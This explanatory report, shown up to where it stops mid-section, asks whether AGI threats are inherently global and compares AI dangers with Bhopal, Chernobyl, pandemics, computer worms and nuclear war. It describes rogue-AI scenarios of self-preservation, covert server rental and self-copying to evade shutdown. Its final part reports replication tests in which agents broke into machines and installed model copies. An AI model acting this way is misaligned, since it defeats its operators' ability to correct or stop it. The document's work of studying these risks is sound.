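# Are AGI threats global by nature, and should AI safety be treated as collective security?

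## The claim that a rogue AI anywhere threatens everyone

On 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that uncontrolled AI is a threat that national borders cannot stop and that "none can contain alone". Bengio is a computer scientist in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. He is one of the best-known advocates of the view that an AI system out of human control would endanger people in every country, wherever it was built. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the same meeting that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole (Borenstein 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council...*).

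Some governments had used similar words earlier. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Britain's foreign secretary James Cleverly said that "AI knows no borders", according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). His statement is looser than Bengio's because it covers the technology as a whole, including its benefits. A technology can spread to every country without being able to hurt those that take precautions. Bengio's claim is about harm that no state can stop alone. If he is right, a country could regulate its own AI companies perfectly and still suffer from somebody else's mistake.

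### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A single AGI assistant could do a family's tax return, find the error in an engineer's bridge calculation and draft a letter of complaint to the builder, each as well as someone paid to do it. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio sets a somewhat higher bar, the level of a human expert on basically any cognitive task, excluding physical work. He adds that only performance matters, not whether the system is conscious or thinks the way people do.

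Superintelligence is more capable than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the word common, uses it for any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Much of the literature on rogue AI is about superintelligence, and its conclusions apply to AGI only if AGI leads to something stronger. Bengio thinks it could, possibly within months. An AI as good as the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, all working on a more capable successor.

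Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, so the strongest chatbot on sale three years ago no longer qualifies.

A rogue AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend, and they cannot reliably stop it. A program that does something unwanted but stops when told to is faulty, but not rogue. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as answering questions, to keep her website online whatever happens. The agent works out that it will fail if somebody switches it off, so it rents servers under a false name and runs copies of itself there. She never asked for the copies, and they keep running after she cancels her subscription.

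Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. The shopkeeper has lost control once she presses "cancel" and nothing stops. Misuse, by contrast, is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system that obeys them, as when a fraudster has a program imitate a young man's voice and ring his grandmother to ask for money.

Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, used "rogue AIs" more broadly than this report does, for powerful systems that carry out harmful goals whether or not any human intends the outcome. The term would cover a machine that faithfully executed a terrorist's order, which the definitions above treat as misuse until even the terrorist cannot stop it. Bengio's later work separates misuse from rogue AI. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, lists destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration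 of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs, and he gave the Security Council much the same list. He regards all three as global. The argument about rogue systems concerns only loss of control, so a reader could reject it and still worry a great deal about a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen.

### Where the claim comes from

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats the danger as borderless because a superintelligence would be so powerful. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and he expects the fate of humans to depend in the same way on a machine that outthinks them. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017), which reconstructs the book's central argument, states the key premise that an early superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control. Bostrom calls a lead large enough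 to allow complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". A system with one could go on to form a "singleton", a world order with only one effective agency at the top. On this view, national borders would not stop such a system, because they hold only against opponents of roughly human ability.

The claim can hold even if a rogue AI never dominates the world. If its attack killed most of humanity and wrecked the machines it ran on, the harm would still be global.

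Five years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gave a different reason, based on who could start a catastrophe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks the world has little protection against one because it is in a "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot watch everyone on their territory closely enough to stop every small group, no mechanism reliably solves problems between states when vital interests are at stake, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

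How much those few people matter depends on the technology. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could make one small, bulky nuclear device in a year. In that world, the great majority of cities might well survive. If the same team could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after release at a single point, one success anywhere would be enough for catastrophe, and he expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years. By his rough estimate, halving the number of people with such motives might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because for the worst technologies the number would have to fall to zero.

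Bostrom builds his categories mainly from nuclear, biological and climate examples. His reasoning extends to AI only if AI resembles a pathogen more than a nuclear bomb, which Bengio's essays try to show. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023) points out that an AI system, being software, can copy itself to any other computers it can access, and that the copies can pool what they learn. He also argues that once a recipe for a dangerous system is generally accessible, one or a few genocidal people with the skill and the means would be enough. He contrasts this with a single nuclear bomb, which takes huge capital and expertise to build and has disastrous but local effects.

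In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024), Bengio writes that rogue AIs "could emerge anywhere", through carelessness under the pressure of a military or commercial race, or because somebody with an ideology wants one. He argues that self-preservation can emerge as a goal that no human set, because an AI system with almost any long-term goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running. A superintelligence trying to preserve itself might copy itself to many places across the internet, install its offspring on badly secured computers around the world, and win people over by persuasion or threats in all the major languages. It might try to eliminate people once robots had made it less dependent on them.

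In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues that because a rogue superintelligence "would not respect any border", neither the United States nor China should want the other to make a catastrophic mistake, however much each fears the other's success. He thinks that in the longer term safety needs every country's cooperation, and that poorer countries would have little reason to sign a treaty unless it also shared the benefits of AI and ruled out using it to dominate others.

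*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, states the claim in its title. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their aims line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence made by anything like present methods would therefore have aims that nobody chose, and would pursue them with the matter and energy that humans need to live. The laboratory's nationality and its staff's good intentions would make no difference to that outcome.

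These authors defend two separate propositions. *Superintelligence* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are mostly about how far the harm would reach, while *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is mostly about how many people could start it. Bengio argues for both. The case for treating AI safety as a shared security problem needs both, plus a few steps in the argument that the authors often leave implicit.

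### The argument in five steps

1. A rogue system could act and persist beyond the place where its makers built it. It would have to reach computers, services or people elsewhere, and keep going after its operators tried to stop it.
2. Other countries could neither keep it out nor withstand it, so the harm would reach everyone. This need not mean that everyone dies. Bostrom's own bar for the devastation of civilisation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
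3. People could build such a system in more places than any one state controls.
4. So each country's safety depends on the care that every developer takes, including developers whom it can neither inspect nor punish.
5. So governments should organise AI safety as collective security, an arrangement in which members treat a threat to any one of them as a threat to all and act on it together.

Steps 1, 2 and 3 are separate predictions, and some could be true while others are false. A rogue system might survive for years on a few neglected servers without ever managing to harm a country with ordinary defences, in which case step 1 would be true and step 2 false. Or a rogue system might be able to devastate the world, but only two or three companies, all in one country, could build one. Everyone else's safety would then depend on that country's government, and they would need a commitment from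 it.

Step 4 follows if the three predictions hold. Step 5 is a recommendation, so it also needs a reason to think that acting together would work better than the alternatives. A government could accept step 4 and still conclude that it ought to build the strongest AI first and use it to police the rest of the world.

The argument is conditional on a rogue system arising, and it includes no estimate of how likely that is. According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), Bengio said at a meeting at UN headquarters during the same General Assembly that serious risk requires three conditions: a system has a misaligned goal (one that its makers did not intend), it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to act. The five steps assume the first condition and address the other two.

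Readers who want a probability can use a formula that Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023), offered as a poll for experts. It has four inputs. A is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B is the chance that, given such knowledge, someone will deliberately set such an AI a catastrophic goal. C is the chance that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the chance that existing defences will nevertheless protect us. The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

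A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D).

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. With every input at one half, the result is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19 per cent. Raising D alone to 95 per cent, which means great confidence in existing defences, lowers the result to below 2 per cent. B describes misuse and C describes a rogue system, so someone interested only in rogue systems can replace the middle factor with C. Bengio asked people to supply their own numbers instead of giving his, and suggested averaging over the answers.

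Surveys give a cruder answer. In his 2024 paper on national and international security, Bengio cites a survey of nearly 3,000 published machine-learning researchers, in which between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes from advanced AI as bad as human extinction. These figures reflect experts' intuitions about the entire course of events, so they cannot show which link in the chain a doubtful respondent doubted. Bengio himself says that such figures are not enough, alone, to drive policy.

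### Global, and inherently global

A danger is global if it can harm people in every country wherever it starts, and no country can shut it out alone. It is inherently global if that remains true whatever defences exist. A flaw in a popular operating system is a small-scale example of a danger that is global but not inherently so. Offices all over the world are exposed from the first attack until a patch is released. An office that then installs the patch is safe, even if neighbouring offices don't install it.

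In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers an easy way to cause destruction. It closes when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage, or when people lose the ability to cause the damage. If neither ever happens, the world is permanently vulnerable. Calling AGI threats "inherently global" implies a permanent vulnerability. That is a claim about every defence anyone might yet invent, so it is much harder to support than a claim about the defences of 2026.

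Bengio's statements differ on whether the threat is inherently global. At the UN headquarters meeting, he said that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, it is "almost certain" that some AIs will be smart enough to get through human defences. This comes close to saying that the threat is inherently global, but it depends on alignment remaining unsolved as capabilities grow. In his 2023 FAQ, Bengio allowed that safe AI systems could help people build stronger defences, for example by detecting pathogens or securing computers, but he warned against relying on that alone. A year later, he wrote that whether well-behaved AIs could defeat a minority of rogue ones depends on the balance between attack and defence, and that an attacker free to choose its weapon, such as a new disease, might have a strong advantage. On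 this later view, the danger is global for as long as attackers have the advantage, and that could change.

The distinction matters to any government with a limited budget. A government that expects good defences to arrive in time can fund them at home and worry less about foreign laboratories. If no defence could ever hold, it can rely only on prevention, which would have to happen mostly outside its territory.

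## What makes a danger global and what keeps one local

Governments and researchers often call the risks of AI global. In the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at Britain's AI summit in November 2023, governments described many of these risks as "inherently international in nature". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the phrase in arguing that states have an international legal obligation to address the threat from AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Beijing-based organisation, asserts that AI's risks and impacts "inherently transcend national boundaries". Statements like these can refer to at least four properties of a danger:

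- Origin: where the danger can start, and how many people or states could start it.
- Reach: how far the harm can travel from there.
- Barriers: whether a border or a local defence can stop it.
- Toll: how much of humanity it could kill or ruin.

A danger is global because of its reach and the lack of barriers against it. Its origin doesn't make it global, but does determine how many governments would have to act to prevent the harm. The damage it would do determines how much prevention is worth.

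Asteroids show how much the reach of one kind of danger can vary. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, estimates that an object about 30 metres across, big enough to devastate a city, hits the earth roughly once a century. An object about 300 metres across could devastate a country, and hits about once every 100,000 years. One 3 kilometres across would cause worldwide devastation, and hits about once every 10 million years. Most countries could respond to any of these only by moving people out of the way, which helps only if somewhere else is safe.

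How widely a danger reaches is separate from how much harm it does. A rise of 2°C in average temperature would affect every country, yet Willis and colleagues consider it catastrophic only on a local to regional scale. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, reproduce a grid from Bostrom that classifies risks by both scope, from one person to all future generations, and severity, from barely noticeable to crushing. On this grid, a fatal car crash is personal and crushing, while a slight worsening in the taste of everyone's coffee would be global and barely noticeable.

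A danger's death toll is not completely independent of its reach, because no single event can kill most of humanity without reaching most of humanity. But the toll can be independent of the other two. For example, only a few governments could start a nuclear war, and smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century even though a vaccine had existed since 1796.

### From Bhopal to nuclear war

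At about one in the morning on 3 December 1984, a safety valve gave way at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, a city of a million people in central India, and methyl isocyanate gas escaped while most residents slept. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) puts the leak at more than 40 tons and the immediate deaths at no fewer than 3,800, with a reported 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. Three weeks before the leak, the plant's staff had turned off the device that should have neutralised the gas. They had also taken the coolant out of the tank's refrigeration unit for use elsewhere, and the flare system for burning off leaks had been out of action for three months.

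*Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* (McCord, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2023) reports that the gas spread about 7 kilometres around the plant. That figure is approximate because the computer models of the plume were very imprecise without local weather data, according to *Epidemiologic Methods Lessons Learned from Environmental Public Health Disasters*. The damage to health may have reached further. McCord and colleagues compared people who were in the womb at the time with older and younger people, both near the city and far from it. Within 100 kilometres, boys made up 64 per cent of the children born between 1981 and 1984 but only 60 per cent of those born in 1985, which fits other evidence that male fetuses suffer more from stress. Beyond 100 kilometres, the ratio did not change. Men born within 100 kilometres in 1985 also reported cancer about eight times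 as often as other men, but this estimate is based on very few cases, since only 17 of the 7,031 men in the sample reported cancer.

Even by the widest estimate, the harm stayed well inside India. The gas thinned as it spread, and nothing produced more of it once the tank was empty, so distance alone was enough to protect Delhi.

The causes of the Bhopal disaster were less local than the harm. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of an American company, Union Carbide, and its safety equipment was far below the standard of a sister plant in West Virginia. Broughton argues that enforceable international rules for hazardous industries would have made Bhopal significantly safer. Countries can therefore have good reasons to agree on common rules even for a danger that never crosses a border.

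Fallout from Chernobyl did cross borders. The reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 and released radioactive material for about ten days, high enough for the wind to carry it across Europe. On 28 April, before the Soviet government had told anyone abroad, a worker's contaminated shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. The amount that fell in each place depended largely on rain, which brought the material down. In Britain, more than 2,000 kilometres from the reactor, regulators restricted the sale of sheep from nearly 10,000 farms and did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

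The fallout from Chernobyl thinned as it spread, which limited the deaths. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. A group of UN agencies and the three worst-affected governments estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 people among those with the highest doses would eventually die of the radiation. In Wales the accident mostly cost farmers money. Countries could not stop the fallout from crossing their borders, but a working food inspectorate could stop people from eating contaminated meat.

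A danger that copies itself is not diluted as it spreads. If a patient infects two people, and each of them infects two more, the twentieth round brings over a million new cases, and the last case is as infectious as the first. The World Health Organization learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019 and described COVID-19 as a pandemic ten weeks later. It estimates that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic, or about one in every 500 people in the world.

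Border controls limited the pandemic in some places. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which regions could best survive a global catastrophe, reports that the more democratic island nations ran more effective border controls and had fewer pandemic deaths. New Zealand kept COVID-19 largely out until most of its adults had received a vaccine, but this required nearly closing its borders for two years, and few countries have an ocean to help them. Among places that are not islands, those with less income inequality had lower excess mortality. This suggests that conditions inside a country also mattered, though the correlation could have other explanations. Smallpox had no animal host, so once vaccination teams had worked through every country where it remained, there was no natural source from which it could return. The last natural case was in Somalia in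 1977.

Computer worms copy themselves too, and much faster. WannaCry, which appeared on 12 May 2017, searched for Windows computers with a particular flaw, installed itself on each one it found, and scrambled the files so that the attackers could demand money to restore them. By the end of that weekend, Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. The worm had also disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. It spread so widely because offices around the world ran the same operating system with the same flaw.

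But Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, which fixed the flaw on any computer whose owner had installed it. On the first day, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address before doing any damage. He registered the address. Copies that could reach it shut down, and the outbreak collapsed.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military hackers, hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a tax program that much of Ukrainian business used. Inside a company, it took passwords from one machine's memory and used them to log in to others, so a single unpatched computer could infect patched ones. It then spread abroad through companies' internal networks. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and the White House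 put the worldwide damage at $10 billion. Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya did not search the open internet for victims, so it stopped spreading once it had infected the networks it could reach from inside. Neither worm caused any confirmed deaths.

Nuclear war would spread harm far beyond its targets, even though the weapons don't copy themselves. Jehn and colleagues name nine states that have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The blasts would destroy the places they hit, and smoke from burning cities could then block sunlight and cut harvests far from the fighting. Countries that import food, fuel or fertiliser would suffer even if their skies stayed clear. Willis and colleagues write that such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly.

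The harm would still be uneven. The Southern Hemisphere has no nuclear-armed states and would probably cool less, while frost could damage most drinking-water systems north of 25 degrees latitude. After reviewing 152 documents on seven kinds of catastrophe, Jehn and colleagues concluded that no place on earth is resilient against all of them. Australia came closest, but it would still need foreign trade. They counted a protective factor even if only one paper mentioned it, so their choice of countries is more illustrative than exact. Willis and colleagues say that severe ecological damage after a nuclear war could cause human extinction, but the review *Extinction of the human species* finds it unclear how plausible nuclear war or pandemics are as causes of extinction.

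Trade can also reduce the harm from a disaster. After Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, erupted in 1815, bad weather ruined harvests in Europe. Jehn and colleagues report that only grain from Russia averted famine there.

| Case | Origin | Reach | Barriers | Toll | What set the reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, 1984 | Any plant storing the gas | About 7 km, with possible health effects to 100 km | Distance | At least 3,800 immediate deaths; 15,000–20,000 reported later | Dilution, and a single tank |
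| Chernobyl, 1986 | Any country with an unsafe reactor | Much of Europe, thinly | None against the cloud; food controls helped | About 30 early deaths; up to 4,000 later among the most exposed | Wind and rain extended it, dilution weakened it |
| Smallpox | Any infected traveller | Worldwide | Vaccination | About 300 million deaths in the twentieth century | Copying, until vaccination ended it |
| COVID-19 | A single outbreak | Worldwide within months | Closed borders for some islands; later vaccines | 14.9 million excess deaths in two years | Copying and air travel |
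| WannaCry, 2017 | Anyone with the attack code | 150 countries in a weekend | A patch | No confirmed deaths | Copying and shared software, until a researcher found its off switch |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Any group able to corrupt a software supplier | Dozens of countries | Disconnection; patches were not enough | No confirmed deaths; about $10 billion | Copying through company networks, and no search beyond them |
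| Nuclear war | Nine states | Worldwide | Few; less cooling in the south | Possibly billions of deaths | Smoke and trade |

The dangers covered here that have reached the whole world, or could, either copy themselves or damage something all countries share, such as the atmosphere or the food trade. None of them reaches that far through physical force alone. Even a nuclear explosion's blast stays within a few kilometres.

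A danger can also reach the whole world without killing a large share of its people. Jehn and colleagues cite a common threshold for a global catastrophe, which is the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's people within months or years. Even the 1918 influenza killed only about 3 to 6 per cent of the people then alive, or 50 to 100 million by the figures that Grey and Segerie use.

### Sorting the dangers of AGI

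In March 2025, about 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss how advanced AI could affect national security. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), an account of the meeting, lists six dangers: loss of control to a rogue superintelligence, malicious use, the decline of countries that adopt AI too slowly, the gradual displacement of people from decisions, war between AI powers, and global tyranny under whoever controls the strongest system.

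They also suggest different remedies for different futures. If AI barely improves, they suggest wider adoption and stronger cyber defences, both of which a government can pursue at home. If a superintelligence that nobody can control becomes possible, they suggest international cooperation to prevent anyone from building it. It would be odd to call both situations global in the same sense.

The table below sorts seven commonly discussed dangers by the four properties. The entries are rough because nobody has seen most of these dangers at full scale.

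| Danger | Origin | Reach at first | Barriers | Toll | What could make it global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A few developers now, perhaps many later | Disputed | Disputed | Anything from a nuisance to extinction | Self-copying, or power over shared systems |
| AI-assisted biological weapon | Anyone with a capable model, materials and some laboratory skill | The place of release | Border closures and vaccines, for a time | Possibly hundreds of millions of deaths | A pathogen that passes between people |
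| Self-spreading cyberattack | Many states and criminal groups | Worldwide, wherever people run the same software | Patches and disconnection | Mostly money, unless power or water fails for long | It is worldwide already |
| Government repression | Any government | One country | Borders protect everyone else | Freedom, and some lives | Imitation and export |
| Dominance by one state or company | The one or two leaders | Worldwide | None, if the lead is large enough | Self-government everywhere | It is global by definition |
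| Battlefield errors | Any armed force that relies on AI | The war zone | Staying out of the war | That of the war | Escalation to nuclear war |
| Job losses | Wherever employers adopt AI | One labour market | Labour law, taxes and retraining, in part | Livelihoods | Competition between exporters |

How far several of these dangers spread depends on older hazards that AI could make worse. Willis and colleagues expect AI to amplify existing catastrophic risks, including those from nuclear war and pandemics. If an AI model helps a terrorist prepare anthrax, which very rarely passes from person to person, the attack will resemble the Bhopal disaster in devastating one city but having little direct effect on others. If it helps him prepare a contagious virus, the attack could spread as COVID-19 did. Even if the model is the same in both cases, only the contagious virus gives every other country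 a direct interest in the safeguards where the attack starts.

Battlefield errors can also be local. If a targeting program mistakes a wedding for a convoy, the guests are harmed, but a country a thousand miles away is in no physical danger. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, worries about miscalculation, unintended escalation, and AI weakening confidence in a second strike, the ability to hit back after an attack that nuclear-armed states rely on. If such a state came to fear that AI could help an enemy find and destroy its missiles first, it would have a reason to launch early in a crisis. A faulty warning could then cause a worldwide catastrophe, which is why Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke treat military AI as a global risk in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. Most errors would not go that far, though, and only a few countries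 have nuclear weapons.

Repression is close to a purely local danger. A government that uses AI to read every message and recognise every face harms its own people, and its border usually protects everyone else. If fifty governments bought the same system from the same supplier, much of humanity could live under it without any harm crossing a border, and one country's refusal to buy would still protect its own citizens completely. Many writers on catastrophic risk would not count this as one global catastrophe because, as *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* explains, they do not add up independent small events. They look for a single decisive event, several at once, or one chain of events. That standard seems too strict if one company's sales link the fifty cases, but the remedy would still differ from the remedy for a virus. Export controls on the supplier and support for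 the victims would do more than a joint defence against an outside attack.

Unemployment spreads between countries through competition. A country could protect its accountants by requiring a human signature on every set of accounts, but it could not stop foreign firms from using AI to undercut its exporters. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list two separate security risks: decline from adopting AI too slowly and displacement from adopting it too fast. A finance minister might see little room between them. Still, governments can use taxes, benefits and retraining to reduce the harm, and foreign competition takes time to arrive.

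Rivalry can spread carelessness as well as unemployment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that institutions may favour stronger safeguards but hold back for fear of losing ground to faster rivals. A company in one country that skips a safety test puts pressure on companies everywhere to skip it too. Each resulting accident might stay local, as the Bhopal disaster did, even though international competition caused it.

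Of these dangers, dominance would affect the most countries, but the fewest actors could cause it. One government or company would need a lead so large that nobody could resist it, which Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage". Its AI could obey it perfectly, so better control over AI systems would not help anyone else and might strengthen the dominant party. Other countries could lose their independence even if nobody died, and they would have to act before the lead became decisive. But the behaviour of very few governments matters, perhaps two, whereas any competent laboratory could release a pathogen.

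### Crossing a border without being global

Lawyers disagree about how much of this needs international law. In *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance*, Dalton (2026) doubts whether treaties could or should regulate something as potentially ubiquitous as AI. He wants governments to choose particular problems that cooperation can solve, and suggests starting with armed conflict, especially autonomous weapons. Countries might agree if they have less to bargain over.

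A sceptic can go further and argue that national authorities can deal with perhaps most of the harm that people suffer from AI in an ordinary year. If a hiring program marks down women who apply for jobs in Leeds, the victims, the employer and a competent tribunal are all in Britain. If an AI tutor teaches incorrect chemistry in Lagos, the Nigerian authorities can stop schools from using it. Grey and Segerie mention a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The individual and local harms they describe include car crashes, biased lending and leaks of private data. A treaty would add little to good national law on any of these.

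Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, tried to identify which matters need more than national law. They looked for four conditions: harm that crosses borders, companies that can move to escape strict rules, governments that differ widely in their capacity to regulate, and incompatible standards. They found strong benefits from international action in five of nine policy areas, including model evaluations, incident monitoring and oversight of the companies that rent out computing power. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, bias and the distribution of chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that international cooperation also constrains sovereignty, leaves less room for experiments in regulation and can take years.

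One argument for treating AI dangers as global is that AI does not stay in the country that regulates it. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that people can use AI products across borders and that accidents and misuse also have cross-border effects. They conclude that national regulation may be ineffective at managing risks even within the country that passes it. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, writes that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any one jurisdiction. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) states flatly that AI-related harms cannot be contained within jurisdictions.

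Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that cross-border harms are built into the way companies make AI, with the model from one country, the data from another and the customer in a third. Tran's examples include an Australian mayor who considered suing for defamation after ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. In another, a firm in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and give patients bad advice.

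These examples show that courts need rules for deciding who pays, not that the harm is global. The mayor's case concerned damage to one man's reputation, and the open question was which country's law applied. In the chatbot case, Tran accepts that the local firm's liability may be relatively clear, but the law leaves the foreign developer's responsibility unsettled. The Bhopal victims had a similar problem, since lawyers first sued Union Carbide in the United States and an American judge sent the cases to India. But the plant's foreign ownership did not make the gas a global danger.

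The World Internet Conference's own report cites a European count of 11,079 cyber incidents in the year to June 2024, of which 322, or about 3 per cent, affected more than one EU member state. This fits badly with the claim that such harms cross borders by nature, although many of the attackers were probably in a different country from their victims. The count is only a loose guide to AI, because it covers cyberattacks in general and leaves out spillovers beyond the EU.

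Ho and colleagues make a better argument about the future. They cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If so, a small firm or a criminal group could in a few years afford a capability that only the richest companies can afford today. A government can license the companies on its own territory and block some foreign websites, but it cannot inspect every group abroad that might use such a model to attack its hospitals. National law therefore covers a shrinking share of the people who could cause harms of that kind.

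### Loss of control as the disputed case

A rogue AI system is hard to classify as a local or global danger because it might resemble any of the historical cases. Some losses of control would hardly matter outside one company. For example, an AI agent might run up an enormous bill for rented servers over a weekend before the hosting firm shut them down. At the other extreme, the superintelligence that Bostrom and Bengio fear would be present in every country and more powerful than any of them.

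Training a frontier model takes money, chips and expertise that few organisations have, so in the near term the danger from AGI could start in only a handful of places. In this respect it resembles nuclear war more than smallpox. That would change if costs kept falling or if somebody stole or published a model's parameters.

The toll of an AI catastrophe is the least certain of all. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of its likelihood or consequences. Their summary of measures against each danger lists ways to respond and recover for asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For AI, they wrote that the category did not apply because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. AI systems have become much more capable since that 2024 assessment, but nobody has observed a worldwide loss of control from which to measure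 the damage.

Computer worms are the closest precedents for how far a rogue AI system could spread and what could stop it. Such a system would also be software, and every country has the same operating systems and careless passwords. People who expect the worst can point out that WannaCry could not detect that Hutchins had found its off switch, let alone remove it, whereas a system with human-level skill might do both within minutes and look for a new flaw once the old one was patched. Sceptics can answer that WannaCry was also tiny and ran on ordinary office computers, while a frontier model needs large amounts of specialised hardware, which someone owns and pays to power. However capable it was, a model that could not obtain such hardware secretly would stay where it started, as the gas at Bhopal did.

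## Whether a rogue system could spread from where it was built

The first step of the argument assumes that an AI system can do three things, each harder than the last. It acts at a distance when it runs on its developer's computers and changes something on someone else's over the internet. It copies itself when it puts its weights (the model's trained parameters) on a computer the developer does not control and runs them there. It survives if at least one copy is still running after people have tried to remove the system.

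As long as a rogue system runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can stop it by shutting them down, even if it is acting remotely. Once a copy runs elsewhere, someone else, perhaps a hosting firm in another country, has to find it and switch it off. If copies survive that too, people have lost control of the system.

| Ability | Access | Computing power | Money | Time undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
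| Acting at a distance | A route to the internet, and a target with a weakness or a leaked password | What the developer already provides | None | Minutes or hours |
| Copying | The weights, and control of a suitable machine elsewhere | One or two specialised chips for a small model, many more for a frontier model | Rent, or nothing on a hijacked machine | Long enough to transfer the weights and start the model |
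| Surviving | New machines as people close the old ones | The same again for every copy | Steady income, or steady theft | Long enough for each copy to replace itself |

For a small model, money is the least of these obstacles. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) estimates that renting a chip that can run one costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. An agent that could do freelance work or run a modest fraud might earn that much.

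### Tests of copying

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an early analysis of the problem in November 2024. METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a threat in their own right. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden clusters of rogue AI. Yet it gave low priority to testing for this danger specifically, because it considered general autonomy and adaptability more important to measure.

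In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which divides replication into obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new computers and persisting there. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 task families. But RepliBench scored the parts separately, and a model with an even chance at each of four stages would complete all four only about 6 per cent of the time. The institute's broader measure of replication ability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

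Air and colleagues at Palisade Research in California tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They told an agent on one machine to break into another, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start it. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model from China, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, or 81 per cent, whereas Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, had succeeded in 6 per cent.

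The Anthropic result shows that Claude could install a model on a hijacked machine, but not that it could escape from Anthropic. Claude had no access to its own weights, so it copied those of a Qwen model.

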